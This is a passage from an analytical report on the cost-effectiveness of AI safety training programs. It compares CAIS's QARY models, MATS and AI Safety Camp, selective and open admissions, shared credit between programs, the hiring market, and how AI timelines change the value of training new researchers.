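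| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on a more relevant topic | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

These events cost little per person, and the people they reached were already doing research. Some were professors, whom the model counts as ten scientists each. The last stage of the model therefore divides the events' results by only about 14.

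These totals require only a very small change in each participant's research. The modellers guess that half of the researchers in the Trojan Detection Challenge were already working on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. In the model, 2% of their research moves to trojans after the contest, which raises the average to 5.15. Nobody could see a shift that small in one researcher's record, and detecting it in a group would take a large study.

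The social's result is the hardest to believe. Its first-stage benefit implies about 300 attendees, at $17 each, and the modellers counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The final benefit is 150 QARYs, or half a QARY per person, while an average scientist's entire career in adversarial robustness, starting today, is worth at most 4.5 QARYs. One reader who went through the code found that, in the model, the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research by about 25%, and was surprised that a single event could do so much. The reader also thought an input might be wrong, because the code appeared to spread the effect over 400 people when about 312 attended in a typical run, but this possible error matters much less than the doubt about the 25%.

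A donor with $1 million could not buy 29,000 quality-adjusted research years, because the money would pay for 192 NeurIPS socials and the conference happens only once a year. The modellers expect workshops and prizes to scale better, and would fund several kinds of event.

A workshop's average cost-effectiveness can mislead someone deciding how much to spend on it. The full workshop costs $75,000 more than the cheaper version, all of it in awards, and produces 110 more QARYs. The extra money therefore produces about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half the full workshop's average of 3,300. By the model's figures, this is still almost nine times as cost-effective as paying the scientist, so cutting the awards would make sense only if the $75,000 had a better use.

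### Objections to the models

The modellers acknowledge that the weights are guesses. They filled in most of the assumptions second-hand "following a short moment of thought", then adjusted them to be consistent with each other and to reconcile the views of CAIS staff and outside practitioners. CAIS published a spreadsheet that defines every parameter and gives its value, with a separate tab for the most contentious ones. A reader of the student results still wanted to know which inputs came from evidence, such as participant surveys, and which came from the views of CAIS staff.

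The weights can affect the estimate more than any other input. The previous section's hypothetical program added researchers at $87,500 each, or about 11 per $1 million. If they all start now as average scientists working on adversarial robustness, and the time discount is the only adjustment, they supply about 51 QARYs. The same number of engineers would supply 5, and the same number of scientists working on trojans would supply 510. An evaluator who measured the conversion rate perfectly could therefore still misestimate the benefit by a factor of 100 by using the wrong weights.

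In the comments, the modellers defended the tenfold gap in weight between an average scientist and a new PhD. They argued that few graduates become scientists, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. That supports a large gap, though senior people have also had many more years to collect citations.

They concede that two reasonable people could reach results for relevance that are a thousand times apart. They asked practitioners what participants worked on and how a program might have changed it, but call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommend comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group.

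**The results are stable only by a loose standard.** The modellers also varied less contentious assumptions, such as fixed costs, wages, job prospects and the gap between scientists and other researchers, and found the results "surprisingly stable". Only one of these changes, to the student group's estimate, altered a program's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about three or more. But the stipends, the scientist and the student group are all within a factor of 2.5 of each other, so smaller errors could still change their order. Errors of that size would not close the gap between Atlas and the stipends.

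**Atlas's main organisers did not check the figures for their program.** The modellers contacted them, but they were too busy to help. The modellers say they compensated by making optimistic assumptions wherever they were very unsure about an outside program. For example, they assumed that Atlas participants who skipped a PhD would do much better in research than similar people from other programs. They also warn that Atlas was about to reduce its stipends, which would have lowered its cost. Atlas's benefit would have to be more than seven times larger to match the PhD student, and relevance might be the only point on which the organisers could have disagreed by that much. They could also have objected to the whole exercise, because Atlas had broader aims than technical safety research and the models don't count progress towards them.

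A reader could not find the tenfold ability in the code. They reported that every ability setting in the published parameter files was 1, and that the average ability came out as 1 for all the models. They asked where the 10 was, and nobody has replied. The answer matters little for the student programs, whose abilities are fairly close to 1, but for the grants to researchers it accounts for the difference between the first two columns of the earlier comparison. The modellers' own derivation of the 84 QARYs includes the tenfold ability, so they evidently meant to use it and may have set it somewhere the reader did not look. Outsiders have to trust the figure until someone reruns the published code and gets 84.

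The modellers say they leave out interactions between programs. Suppose a student will produce one QARY only if she first joins a student group and then receives a stipend. If evaluators assess each program by assuming the other is in place, they will credit each with the full QARY and count it twice. A funder who closed the lower-ranked program because of these evaluations would lose the whole benefit of both.

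QARYs count only research, so lobbyists, politicians and military leaders produce none, even if their work improves safety. A program that trains policy staff would score zero, as would a technical fellow who left research to write regulations. To compare such programs with research training, the modellers suggest setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits.

The modellers argue that choosing between programs requires assumptions like these anyway, and that writing them down lets people see where they disagree. For example, two funders who argue about whether to support students or professionals may discover that they differ only about the discount rate, which reflects how urgent they think the research is. The modellers chose not to estimate how much the research reduces the risk of catastrophe, because that would need much stronger assumptions than estimating research years.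 They also say that the models should inform decisions rather than settle them, and that a program with a low score may still be worth funding alongside others.

This defence works better for the formula than for the results. A funder who rejects CAIS's view of professors or trojans can still learn something by putting their own weights into the formula. But the figure of 340 QARYs per $1 million is of little use to anyone who does not share most of those views.

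### Since 2023

CAIS does not appear to have published a newer version of the models. A reader asked under the post whether CAIS had changed its own programs because of the results or still relied on the approach, but got no answer there. The modellers had urged people who disagreed with them to publish their own quantitative models, and few seem to have done so. Arb is a rare example of another group using QARYs. It roughly converted its AI Safety Camp estimate to about 75 QARYs per $1 million, before accounting for any delay in starting research.

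In 2026 an undergraduate who was choosing a career published a calculator for the value of one more early-career safety researcher, having found only one earlier attempt at the question, from 2022. The calculator also adjusts years of research for quality, but more simply. It assumes that a new researcher produces 0.3 of the average researcher's output in each of the first two years, 0.7 in each of the next two and 0.8 after that. It ends the career when AI reaches human level, by default around 2033, instead of applying a discount. Someone who graduates in 2029 would have about 3.6 years of research, worth 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

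The calculator then converts research into a reduction in risk, a step the CAIS modellers avoided. It assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%, and arrives at a benefit equal to about $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. The student was least confident about the 5%, which nobody has measured. The calculator cannot replace the CAIS models, because it values a career regardless of which program, if any, led to it. It also treats all safety research as equally relevant, although relevance is the factor that matters most in CAIS's results.

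Three years later, Thomas-Walters still found no published results from the kind of control groups the modellers had asked for. Without such results, anyone rebuilding the models today would have to guess, as CAIS did, how much a program changes what people work on.

The 2023 scores don't carry over directly to current programs either. Each score values research from the start of the program, and at a 20% annual discount, a QARY that began to count in July 2026 is worth about half of one from July 2023. Prices have changed too. MATS's computing allowance for one technical fellow could now cost nearly as much as the entire stipend program in the models.

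## Open low-cost programs and selective high-cost ones

AI Safety Camp could take about 37 people for the roughly $44,000 that MATS spends on one fellow. MATS is the better use of the money only if that fellow adds more than the 37 camp participants combined. That depends on how much researchers differ in what they contribute, how well a program can pick the best of them, and how much it helps them.

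### The case for taking a few

The case for selectivity starts from the claim that a few people do most of the valuable research. Thomas Kwa, criticising AI Safety Camp in January 2024, called impact "heavy-tailed" in this way and concluded that evaluators should add up the value of alumni's research instead of counting researchers. A MATS team member thought it plausible that one to five scholars accounted for most of the summer 2023 cohort's impact. The team had not yet checked, because a scholar's impact takes 3 to 12 months to become visible. The claim is probably broadly right, but no program appears to have published a measurement of it.

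When applicants differ in talent, a selective program benefits only if it can identify the more talented ones. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork", because applications predict mentors' later ratings so poorly. In three cohorts, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted whether they were admitted but not how their mentors later rated them.

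Applications did somewhat better at predicting who would publish. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model built on fellows' applications ranked a fellow who published above one who didn't 72–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MATS tested the model on the same small groups it had used to build it, so the true figures are probably lower.

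These results understate what selection can do, because only people who were admitted receive ratings. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. MATS also found that mentors almost never chose applicants from the bottom tenth of those who reached the last stage, so its selection process appears to screen out weak applicants. But the argument from heavy tails also depends on identifying the few exceptional applicants, and there is little evidence that the process can do this.

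People also disagree about what "best" means. In an online exchange with MATS, a critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that the typical fellow had got worse as the cohorts grew, and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS replied that fellows' technical ability had risen, and that most mentors want people who can run experiments well. In MATS's later analysis, the average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, which supports neither side. But mentors chose these fellows themselves, so their ratings probably wouldn't show a decline in qualities they hadn't selected for.

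In a MATS survey of summer 2023 scholars, 61% attributed at least half of the program's value to their mentor. Most mentors give up time on their own research to take another scholar, so it matters who gets that time. Giving it to the strongest applicants makes sense if mentoring raises everyone's output by the same percentage. A mentor who makes people 20% more productive adds 2 units by helping someone who would have produced 10, but only 0.2 by helping someone who would have produced 1. But if mentoring mainly teaches things that strong applicants would soon work out alone, a weaker applicant may gain more.

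### The case for taking many

Selective programs turn away some people they would have been glad to have. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that in summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the last stage, where mentors choose. Mentors ranked 189 of them, but only 126 received offers. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small.

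Selection also takes applicants' time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including four on the general form and 13 on applications to particular mentors. If everyone who applied for summer 2026 spent four hours on the form, and the 804 who reached the last stage spent another 13, applicants spent about 19,000 hours in total, or 150 per offer. At $30 an hour, that time is worth about $4,600 per offer, nearly four times what AI Safety Camp spends per participant. The estimate is weak because it relies on one person's hours, and yeedrag reused much of the general form for other fellowships.

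Part-time remote programs reach people who cannot leave a job or move to Berkeley. They also let people find out cheaply that the work doesn't suit them. One former participant in the camp wrote that it helped them learn that policy research was not the right choice, while their research partner became a professional researcher. The first outcome doesn't count toward the camp's conversion rate, even though it may have saved that person a year and a funder an upskilling grant.

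Open programs can also add teachers. AI Safety Camp invites anyone to propose a project, and Linda Linsefors, then one of its organisers, said it handles leads' inexperience by having each lead write a plan, with help if necessary, and then work on the project with the team. She thought this was much easier than mentoring people in general. In return, the leads get help with their own ideas.

### The argument over AI Safety Camp and MATS

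Kwa argued that the best applicants now went to MATS and similar programs. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's warning that it might close, he reasoned that if this left the camp with weaker applicants, the camp might be making poor use of experienced researchers' time.

Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, and said this was deliberate. She wrote that after MATS takes the top mentors and applicants, there are still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. She argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that those programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She was unsure whether only top talent matters, but thought it absurd to claim that selection never fails. As evidence, she cited camp participants who later got into MATS.

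This requires her opponents to prove more than they need to. MATS can be more cost-effective even if its selection is imperfect, as long as the people it misses are worth less, on average, than the cost of finding and training them some other way. The camp's alumni may also have got into MATS because they had improved, which would count in the camp's favour but would not show that MATS had overlooked them.

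She and her co-organiser Remmelt Ellen had a stronger answer about mentors. They said the camp was not competing for MATS mentors because it recruited leads whom few people had heard of. Kwa's point about scarce mentors therefore hardly applied to the camp in its new form, though it remained unclear how much participants learn from leads who are still learning themselves.

Kwa had also complained that the camp listed few recent papers. Linsefors replied that the list covered only work done at the camp, and Ellen counted about 50 outputs, including forum posts. Neither answered Kwa's question about how good the research was.

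Marius Hobbhahn, who attended both programs and now runs Apollo Research, thought MATS had done more for him and had more impact overall. But he guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper, so he considered it clearly worth continuing.

Another commenter, William Kiely, questioned the fiftyfold figure. The camp claimed to produce a researcher for $12,000 to $30,000, and fifty times that is $600,000 to $1.5 million. Kiely asked whether Hobbhahn really thought a MATS researcher cost that much. Linsefors answered that Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant. The camp cost $600 to $3,000 per participant, so a fiftyfold difference would put MATS at $30,000 to $150,000, and she guessed the true figure was around $50,000.

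### How much better the selective program has to be

Kiely's question matters because the gap in cost per additional researcher is much smaller than the gap in price. A larger share of MATS fellows probably enter the field because of the program. The break-even multiple is the number of times more valuable MATS's average additional researcher must be for a dollar to do equal good in both programs:

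**break-even multiple = MATS's cost per additional researcher ÷ the camp's cost per additional researcher**

The table uses $44,000 for a MATS fellow and $1,200 for a camp participant, with a range of conversion rates for each.

| MATS conversion rate | Camp at 1.6% | Camp at 5% | Camp at 8% | Camp at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 15 | 18 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 18 | 29 | 37 |

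With Arb's count of 8% for the camp and the more favourable estimate of 43% for MATS, MATS's researchers have to be about seven times as valuable as the camp's for the two programs to be equally cost-effective. That multiple may since have risen. MATS now advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, which would bring the cost per place to about $57,000 if other costs haven't changed. It also reports a placement rate of 75% for alumni from before 2026, compared with 80% for those from before 2025. Together, these changes would raise the multiple to 10, though recent alumni have had less time to find jobs.

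A hypothetical example can show whether selection alone could make researchers seven times as valuable. Of 1,000 applicants, ten would each produce 100 units of research if they entered the field, and the rest would produce one unit each. The selective program takes 100 people, and the open program draws on the other 900. The example assumes that, within each program, talent doesn't affect who enters the field.

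| Exceptional people the selective program finds | Average value, selective | Average value, open | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, as by chance | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.0 |
| 2 of 10 | 2.98 | 1.88 | 1.6 |
| 5 of 10 | 5.95 | 1.55 | 3.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 8.92 | 1.22 | 7.3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10.90 | 1.00 | 10.9 |

Ten people account for half the value here, and the selective program has to find eight of them to reach a multiple of seven. If the camp's conversion rate is actually 1.6%, the program would need to find only two. If MATS's conversion rate is 20% and the camp's is 8%, even perfect selection would not be enough. A more unequal distribution of value would make the selective program's task easier.

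MATS costs about 37 times as much per person as AI Safety Camp, and better training can justify part of that difference. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with participants and mentors, estimates that a camp project takes about 100 hours. MATS participants work full-time for ten weeks, or 400 hours, with a better-known mentor. Per hour of a participant's time, MATS costs about nine times as much as the camp.

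Peter Barnett, who attended the camp in 2021, suggested weighting the two views instead of choosing between them. He guessed that the camp was so cheap that it would still look good to someone who put 80% on the view that only top talent matters and 20% on the view that a wider net is worthwhile. If the camp's researchers count for nothing on the first view, its expected cost per useful researcher rises fivefold, from $15,000 to $75,000, which is still below the $102,000 estimate for MATS. But this calculation is based on a MATS researcher being equally valuable on both views, and someone who thinks only top talent matters would presumably value MATS's best alumni far more highly.

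Barnett's greater worry was that the camp could do harm. Several of its projects involved advocacy against AI development, and he feared that newcomers who didn't know how unusual their views were within the field might make it look careless. Ellen replied that he had limited each project's scope. One, for example, would assess possible campaigns aimed at Congress but not run any. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good overall. A low cost per participant doesn't account for such harm, and an open program has less control over it.

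The multiples are averages, but a donor usually pays for the last few places. If MATS ranks applicants accurately, the last few it admits are its weakest fellows, and adding five more would achieve less per place than the average. If the ranking near the cut-off is mostly luck, those five would be as good as most other fellows, but so would many of the people MATS rejects. A donor who thinks selection works very well therefore has some reason to fund the first 100 places at MATS and then look elsewhere.

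The camp could use only a small part of MATS's funding. Accepting all 405 applicants to its tenth edition at $1,200 each would have cost about $490,000, roughly as much as 11 MATS fellows. A funder that supports cohorts of 120 fellows can afford both programs, so the choice between them matters more to small donors than to Coefficient Giving.

### Programs that feed each other

Comparing the two programs' costs also assumes that either could replace the other. Ryan Kidd objected to this assumption in a comment on Arb's assessment of the camp. He distinguished between "informed" people, who understand the scope of the problem, and "empowered" people, who can develop solutions and get funded or hired. He thought that informing someone costs much less than empowering them. In his view, funders should judge each program by how well it performs its own function, and give most to whichever function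 is limiting the supply of researchers.

If he is right, the programs are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other exists. A fellowship gets better applicants if courses and camps have prepared them, and a camp achieves more if its best participants have somewhere to go next. MATS's own analysis supports the first point, since MATS concluded that the quality of its fellows depended more on who applied than on how it scored applicants.

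*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges programs by stage in a grid, with BlueDot Impact's courses early; AI Safety Camp, SPAR and ARENA in the middle; and MATS near the end. The grid is partly guesswork, and one reader objected that AI Safety Camp and SPAR did not belong beside full-time paid fellowships.

Linsefors rejects such diagrams altogether. She wrote that people arrive at the camp with all kinds of experience, and that someone who led a project one year may join another person's team the next. She also thought the diagrams made the camp look like a poorer version of MATS. Her objection is fair against any rule that assigns each program a single stage, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared credit.

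### Counting the same person three times

Linsefors, for example, pointed to Hobbhahn's publications when she argued that the camp's alumni had done far more than its list of papers showed. Kidd, raising money for MATS, quoted Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Both may be right, but a funder who gives each program full credit for Apollo will count it twice.

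Suppose 100 people take an online course, 40 of them go on to a remote camp, and 12 of those attend a fellowship and become researchers. None of the 12 would have become researchers if any of the three programs had been missing. The numbers of people are invented, and the prices are the earlier estimates of $150, $1,200 and $44,000.

| Program | Participants | Spending | Cost per researcher, claiming all 12 | Cost per researcher, claiming 4 |
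|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 100 | $15,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| Camp | 40 | $48,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Fellowship | 12 | $528,000 | $44,000 | $132,000 |

Together, the programs add 12 researchers for $591,000, or $49,250 each. But each program can truthfully report all 12 as additional, so adding up the reports would give 36 researchers at about $16,400 each.

Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Each program's share is the average of what it adds when the programs are added one at a time, in every possible order. Here the programs produce no researchers until all three are in place, so whichever comes last adds all 12. Each program comes last in a third of the orders and so gets credit for four.

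The shares now add up correctly, but a funder can't use them to work out how many researchers the field would lose if the course closed. In this example it would lose all 12, but it would lose none if the fellowship could fill its places with equally good people who had never taken the course. Neither alumni counts nor Shapley values show whether the fellowship could do that.

### Applicants, places and mentors in 2025 and 2026

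Recent figures suggest that a shortage of applicants no longer holds the field back. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* describes acceptance rates below 5% as very common. SPAR, which is remote and unpaid, has become nearly as hard to get into as MATS.

| Program | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| SPAR, autumn 2026 | 6,000 | Well over 500 expected | Above 8% |
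| AI Safety Camp, early 2025 | 405 | About 160 | About 40% |

SPAR was easier to get into a year earlier. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applications per project ranged from five to 249. Well-known mentors attract the most applicants, so a program that adds lesser-known mentors increases its total number of places faster than the number of places people want.

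The supply of mentors has grown even faster than the number of fellows, at least at MATS. This comparison is based on MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025* and its page for summer 2026.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Some of the 100 mentors share fellows, so mentor time per fellow may have risen less than the last column implies. But MATS received 115 mentor applications for summer 2025, about twice the number of mentors it used. This fits Linsefors's claim that many capable people remain after MATS makes its selections. It also weakens the argument for reserving mentors for the very best applicants, unless the mentors MATS turned down were much worse than those it took.

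SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later. It typically expects mentors to have at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, so graduates of MATS, the selective program, can mentor in SPAR, the open one. Kidd counted 446 MATS alumni in his appeal for 2026 funding. If one in ten of them led a SPAR project with four mentees, they would create roughly 180 places, about 50% more than MATS's largest cohort.

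## Training people or paying for research

A donor with $80,000 could pay an experienced safety researcher for a year or spend the money on training new ones. The case for training rests on four claims:

- Trained people work in the field for many years.
- Someone else pays for most of those years.
- Researchers are scarcer than money.
- The new researchers' work will come in time to matter.

### How long trained people stay

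A Coefficient Giving grantmaker makes the "multiplier" argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). If someone persuades an equally talented friend to make a career of safety research, the field gains a whole career of work instead of the small amount of research that person could have done in the same time. The grantmaker concludes that many people now joining research and policy organisations would achieve more by founding or helping to start organisations that bring people in.

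The argument only works if it is possible to change people's careers on purpose. As evidence, the grantmaker cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and the careers service 80,000 Hours (20%).

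Few respondents named training programs. Seven named bootcamps run by the research nonprofit Redwood Research, six named MATS and five named the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals. That is at most 18 people, or about 5%. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so it may understate what fellowships do now. Still, it is better evidence for student groups and career advice than for fellowships.

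The grantmaker acknowledges that some respondents came through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of its grantees because it ran the survey. The survey also provides no data on people who attended a program and then did something else. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites what appears to be the same survey, so the two are not independent evidence.

It is also too early to know how long these careers last. AI Safety Camp's first participants have had eight years since the program, and MATS's have had about half that. Some participants have given up other useful work. One reader of the grantmaker's post had met dozens of people with experience in areas such as public health who felt pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills. Another replied that two doctors with public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Two examples are not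 enough to conclude that most such moves are worthwhile, and a full estimate of the programs' benefits would subtract the good that people would have done in their old jobs.

Careers do not have to last decades for training to be worth its price, though, if someone else pays the salaries.

### Who pays the salaries

In their assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin compare about $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's time with about $40,000 to produce a new researcher. The first figure is a rough calculation from LTFF's grants. The second is above their headline range for the camp, so the comparison does not especially favor training.

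They point out that if a company or government then employs the new researcher, the original funder gets all of that person's later research without paying for it. The table shows how much this matters over ten years, assuming the new researcher is as productive as the existing one from the start and earns the same $80,000.

| Ten years of research from | Cost to the funder | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
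| An existing researcher | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| A new researcher, if others pay the salary | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| A new researcher, if the funder pays half | $440,000 | $44,000 |
| A new researcher, if the funder pays it all | $840,000 | $84,000 |

If the same funder pays for both training and salaries, a year of research from a newly trained person always costs more than a year from an existing researcher, however long the career, because the funder pays the same salary plus the cost of training. Training would still make sense if there were no good researchers left to hire for $80,000, or if the new researchers were likely to be better than the existing ones.

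Holton and Yagudin similarly suggest that a funder short of money may do better to support established researchers, while one with more money than promising projects may do better to train new ones. Holton guessed that new researchers are worth more to the field, partly because some will attract outside money.

Some of that outside money may come from other philanthropists. Marius Hobbhahn had an LTFF grant before he attended MATS, and he says philanthropists then supplied Apollo Research's starting capital. Later projects that grew out of AI Safety Camp raised about $600,000 in outside grants, typically starting with $20,000. The camp's donors did not have to provide that money, but if other safety funders did, they could not spend it on other safety research. A new researcher's work is free to the field as a whole only if the salary comes from someone who would not otherwise have funded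 safety.

Holton and Yagudin also distinguish between "pushing" and "pulling" people into the field. Training and upskilling grants push people by helping them through the next stage of a career, while well-paid jobs pull them by giving them a reason to get through it themselves. Pay ranges from about $60,000 for a junior independent researcher to $200,000–300,000 at private organisations, excluding any company shares. Based on these figures, Holton and Yagudin judge pulling to be much more expensive.

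That comparison overstates the cost of recruiting people through jobs, because a salary also buys research. The cost of pulling is the extra pay needed to attract people. Suppose an organisation has ten researchers on $80,000 and could attract two more by offering $100,000. If it has to raise everyone's pay to match, its annual wage bill rises from $800,000 to $1.2 million. Half of the extra $400,000 goes to the two new researchers and half to the existing ten. Training two people for $40,000 each and paying them $80,000 would cost $240,000 in the first year and $160,000 a year after that.

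Higher pay can attract someone with ten years' experience, however, and no fellowship can produce that person in 12 weeks.

### Whether money, people or organisations are scarcest

Money was scarce in 2023, after FTX collapsed, so training more people then would have added to the competition for the same grants. Holton and Yagudin noticed that many open questions in AI safety had no funded researcher working on them, but they could not tell whether the cause was a shortage of people or of money.

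By August 2026, EA Funds was making a different argument for its Transformative AI Fund, saying that the field now lacked organisations more than ways to train people. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. She expects much of the early money to be spent on making the arrival of powerful AI go well. EA Funds thinks only organisations can hire people and run projects on that scale.

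The fund's staff have a stake in this view because they are asking donors for money to start organisations. The extra billions are also a forecast, so organisations cannot spend them yet. But the idea that organisations are scarce predates the fund. Soon after starting Apollo, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ all the available talent. He was writing from experience, though he admitted to being biased as a founder. A field can be short of both money and organisations, since a new organisation needs a founder and a first grant.

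Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field can spend well with the organisations, managers and mentors it has. It limits how many trained people can find useful work. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors and all the places are full, training 30 more juniors adds no research without more supervisors, and the field would need ten more to take on all 30.

Recent evidence from employers suggests that the field is close to this position in technical research. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that many talented juniors were trying to enter the field but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. Teichman describes his findings as impressions, and MATS has an interest in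 concluding that fellowships are valuable to employers. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, also found a good supply of young technical researchers and too few senior people to mentor them. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reported much the same, and found that the organisations most lacked people who could lead work independently.

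Job advertisements support the same conclusion. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on June 17. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. MATS alone had 120 fellows that summer. This comparison makes the job market look worse than it is, because organisations advertise new roles all year and the count leaves out the leading AI companies. Many jobs are also never advertised, though people with good contacts are most likely to get those.

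Ryan Kidd of MATS draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he reports that applications from mentors are growing by 50% a year and applications from scholars even faster, while the number of people working in safety research grows by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be six times its present size in eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times larger, and even tenfold growth over the same period would require 33% a year. He concludes that the main constraints are shortages of founders and training programs.

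Kidd's figures are better evidence that the field needs founders than that it needs more fellowship places. If applications are growing much faster than employment, something after the application stage is limiting how many people find jobs. It could be too little training, as Kidd believes, but the employers Teichman interviewed mostly described a shortage of supervisors. More training would ease that shortage if it produced research managers or people who soon became senior. Training also produces some founders. According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded safety start-ups.

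The scarcest people are often not researchers. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several of the leaders surveyed said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for roles outside technical research. For those roles, a course costing a few hundred dollars may do as much as a $44,000 fellowship if it reaches people who already have the other skills.

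### When training pays off

Suppose $40,000 trains someone who then needs two years before they can do useful research. The value of the training depends on how long human research continues to matter. Someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers in three years will count one year of useful work from this trainee, and someone who expects it to take ten years will count eight.

The table gives the funder's cost per useful year. The last column adds the cost of supporting the trainee through the two years of learning, at the $53,000 a year that LTFF paid for upskilling.

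| Human research matters for | Useful years | Others pay all the wages | Funder pays the salary once useful | Funder pays for learning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $226,000 |
| 5 years | 3 | $13,300 | $93,300 | $128,700 |
| 10 years | 8 | $5,000 | $85,000 | $98,300 |

Buying a year of research today costs $80,000. If others pay the researchers' wages, training costs the same per year of research if human research matters for two and a half more years, and far less if it matters for ten. If the funder pays the wages, training costs more in every row of the table, but only slightly more when human research is forecast to matter for a long time.

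Research done sooner may also be worth more. At the 20% annual discount in the Center for AI Safety's models, a year of research that begins in two years is worth 64% of one that begins now. Applying this discount raises the most favourable three-year figure from $40,000 to $62,500, which is still less than $80,000.

The delay before trainees do useful work matters more when a program is expensive. The earlier estimate for MATS was about $102,000 per additional researcher. With a three-year forecast and a two-year delay, that pays for only one useful year, so the funder would do better to buy research, even if others pay all the wages. If MATS fellows need only six months before they do useful work, each provides two and a half years of it, at about $41,000 a year.

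For anyone who expects powerful AI soon, the argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly people become useful. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker often sees people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and so thinks most of this spending still looks good even if powerful AI is very close. The grantmaker excludes work with much younger people, such as high-school students, from this judgment. These are one experienced person's observations, given without figures. A program could easily collect such figures by asking employers when each of its alumni began to do work the employer would have paid for.

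Some people treat short AI timelines as a reason to train more researchers. Kidd (2023) argues in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that existing teams may not have enough time to do the work in sequence, so more people should work on different approaches at once. This helps if the work can be divided and the new people are ready soon, since someone who needs two years of training can do little to speed up a three-year effort.

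### AI systems that do the research

AI systems already do some of the work junior researchers used to do. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and to put more weight on research judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

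One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed in March 2026 that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety over the following year would always be worse at research than AI systems. This reader expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to programs for beginners. They added that a newcomer who only manages a group of AI agents could soon lose that job to another agent.

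The timing makes this worse, because someone who starts two years of training in late 2026 will look for work in late 2028, when employers may already want fewer juniors.

A more optimistic reader replied that the programs attract very able people who will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they will not need five years of research experience to contribute. This reader also thought that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the risks and what could be done about them, and very little through their research. The pessimist accepted that their argument was much weaker for policy and communications.

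Neither reader offered measurements, and Teichman's interviews covered hiring and working practices but did not test AI on safety research. His findings fit the optimistic reading for people with good judgement and the pessimistic one for people who mainly carry out other people's ideas. At the time of the interviews, most technical employers still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work, which is the kind MATS has mostly trained. But a majority expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

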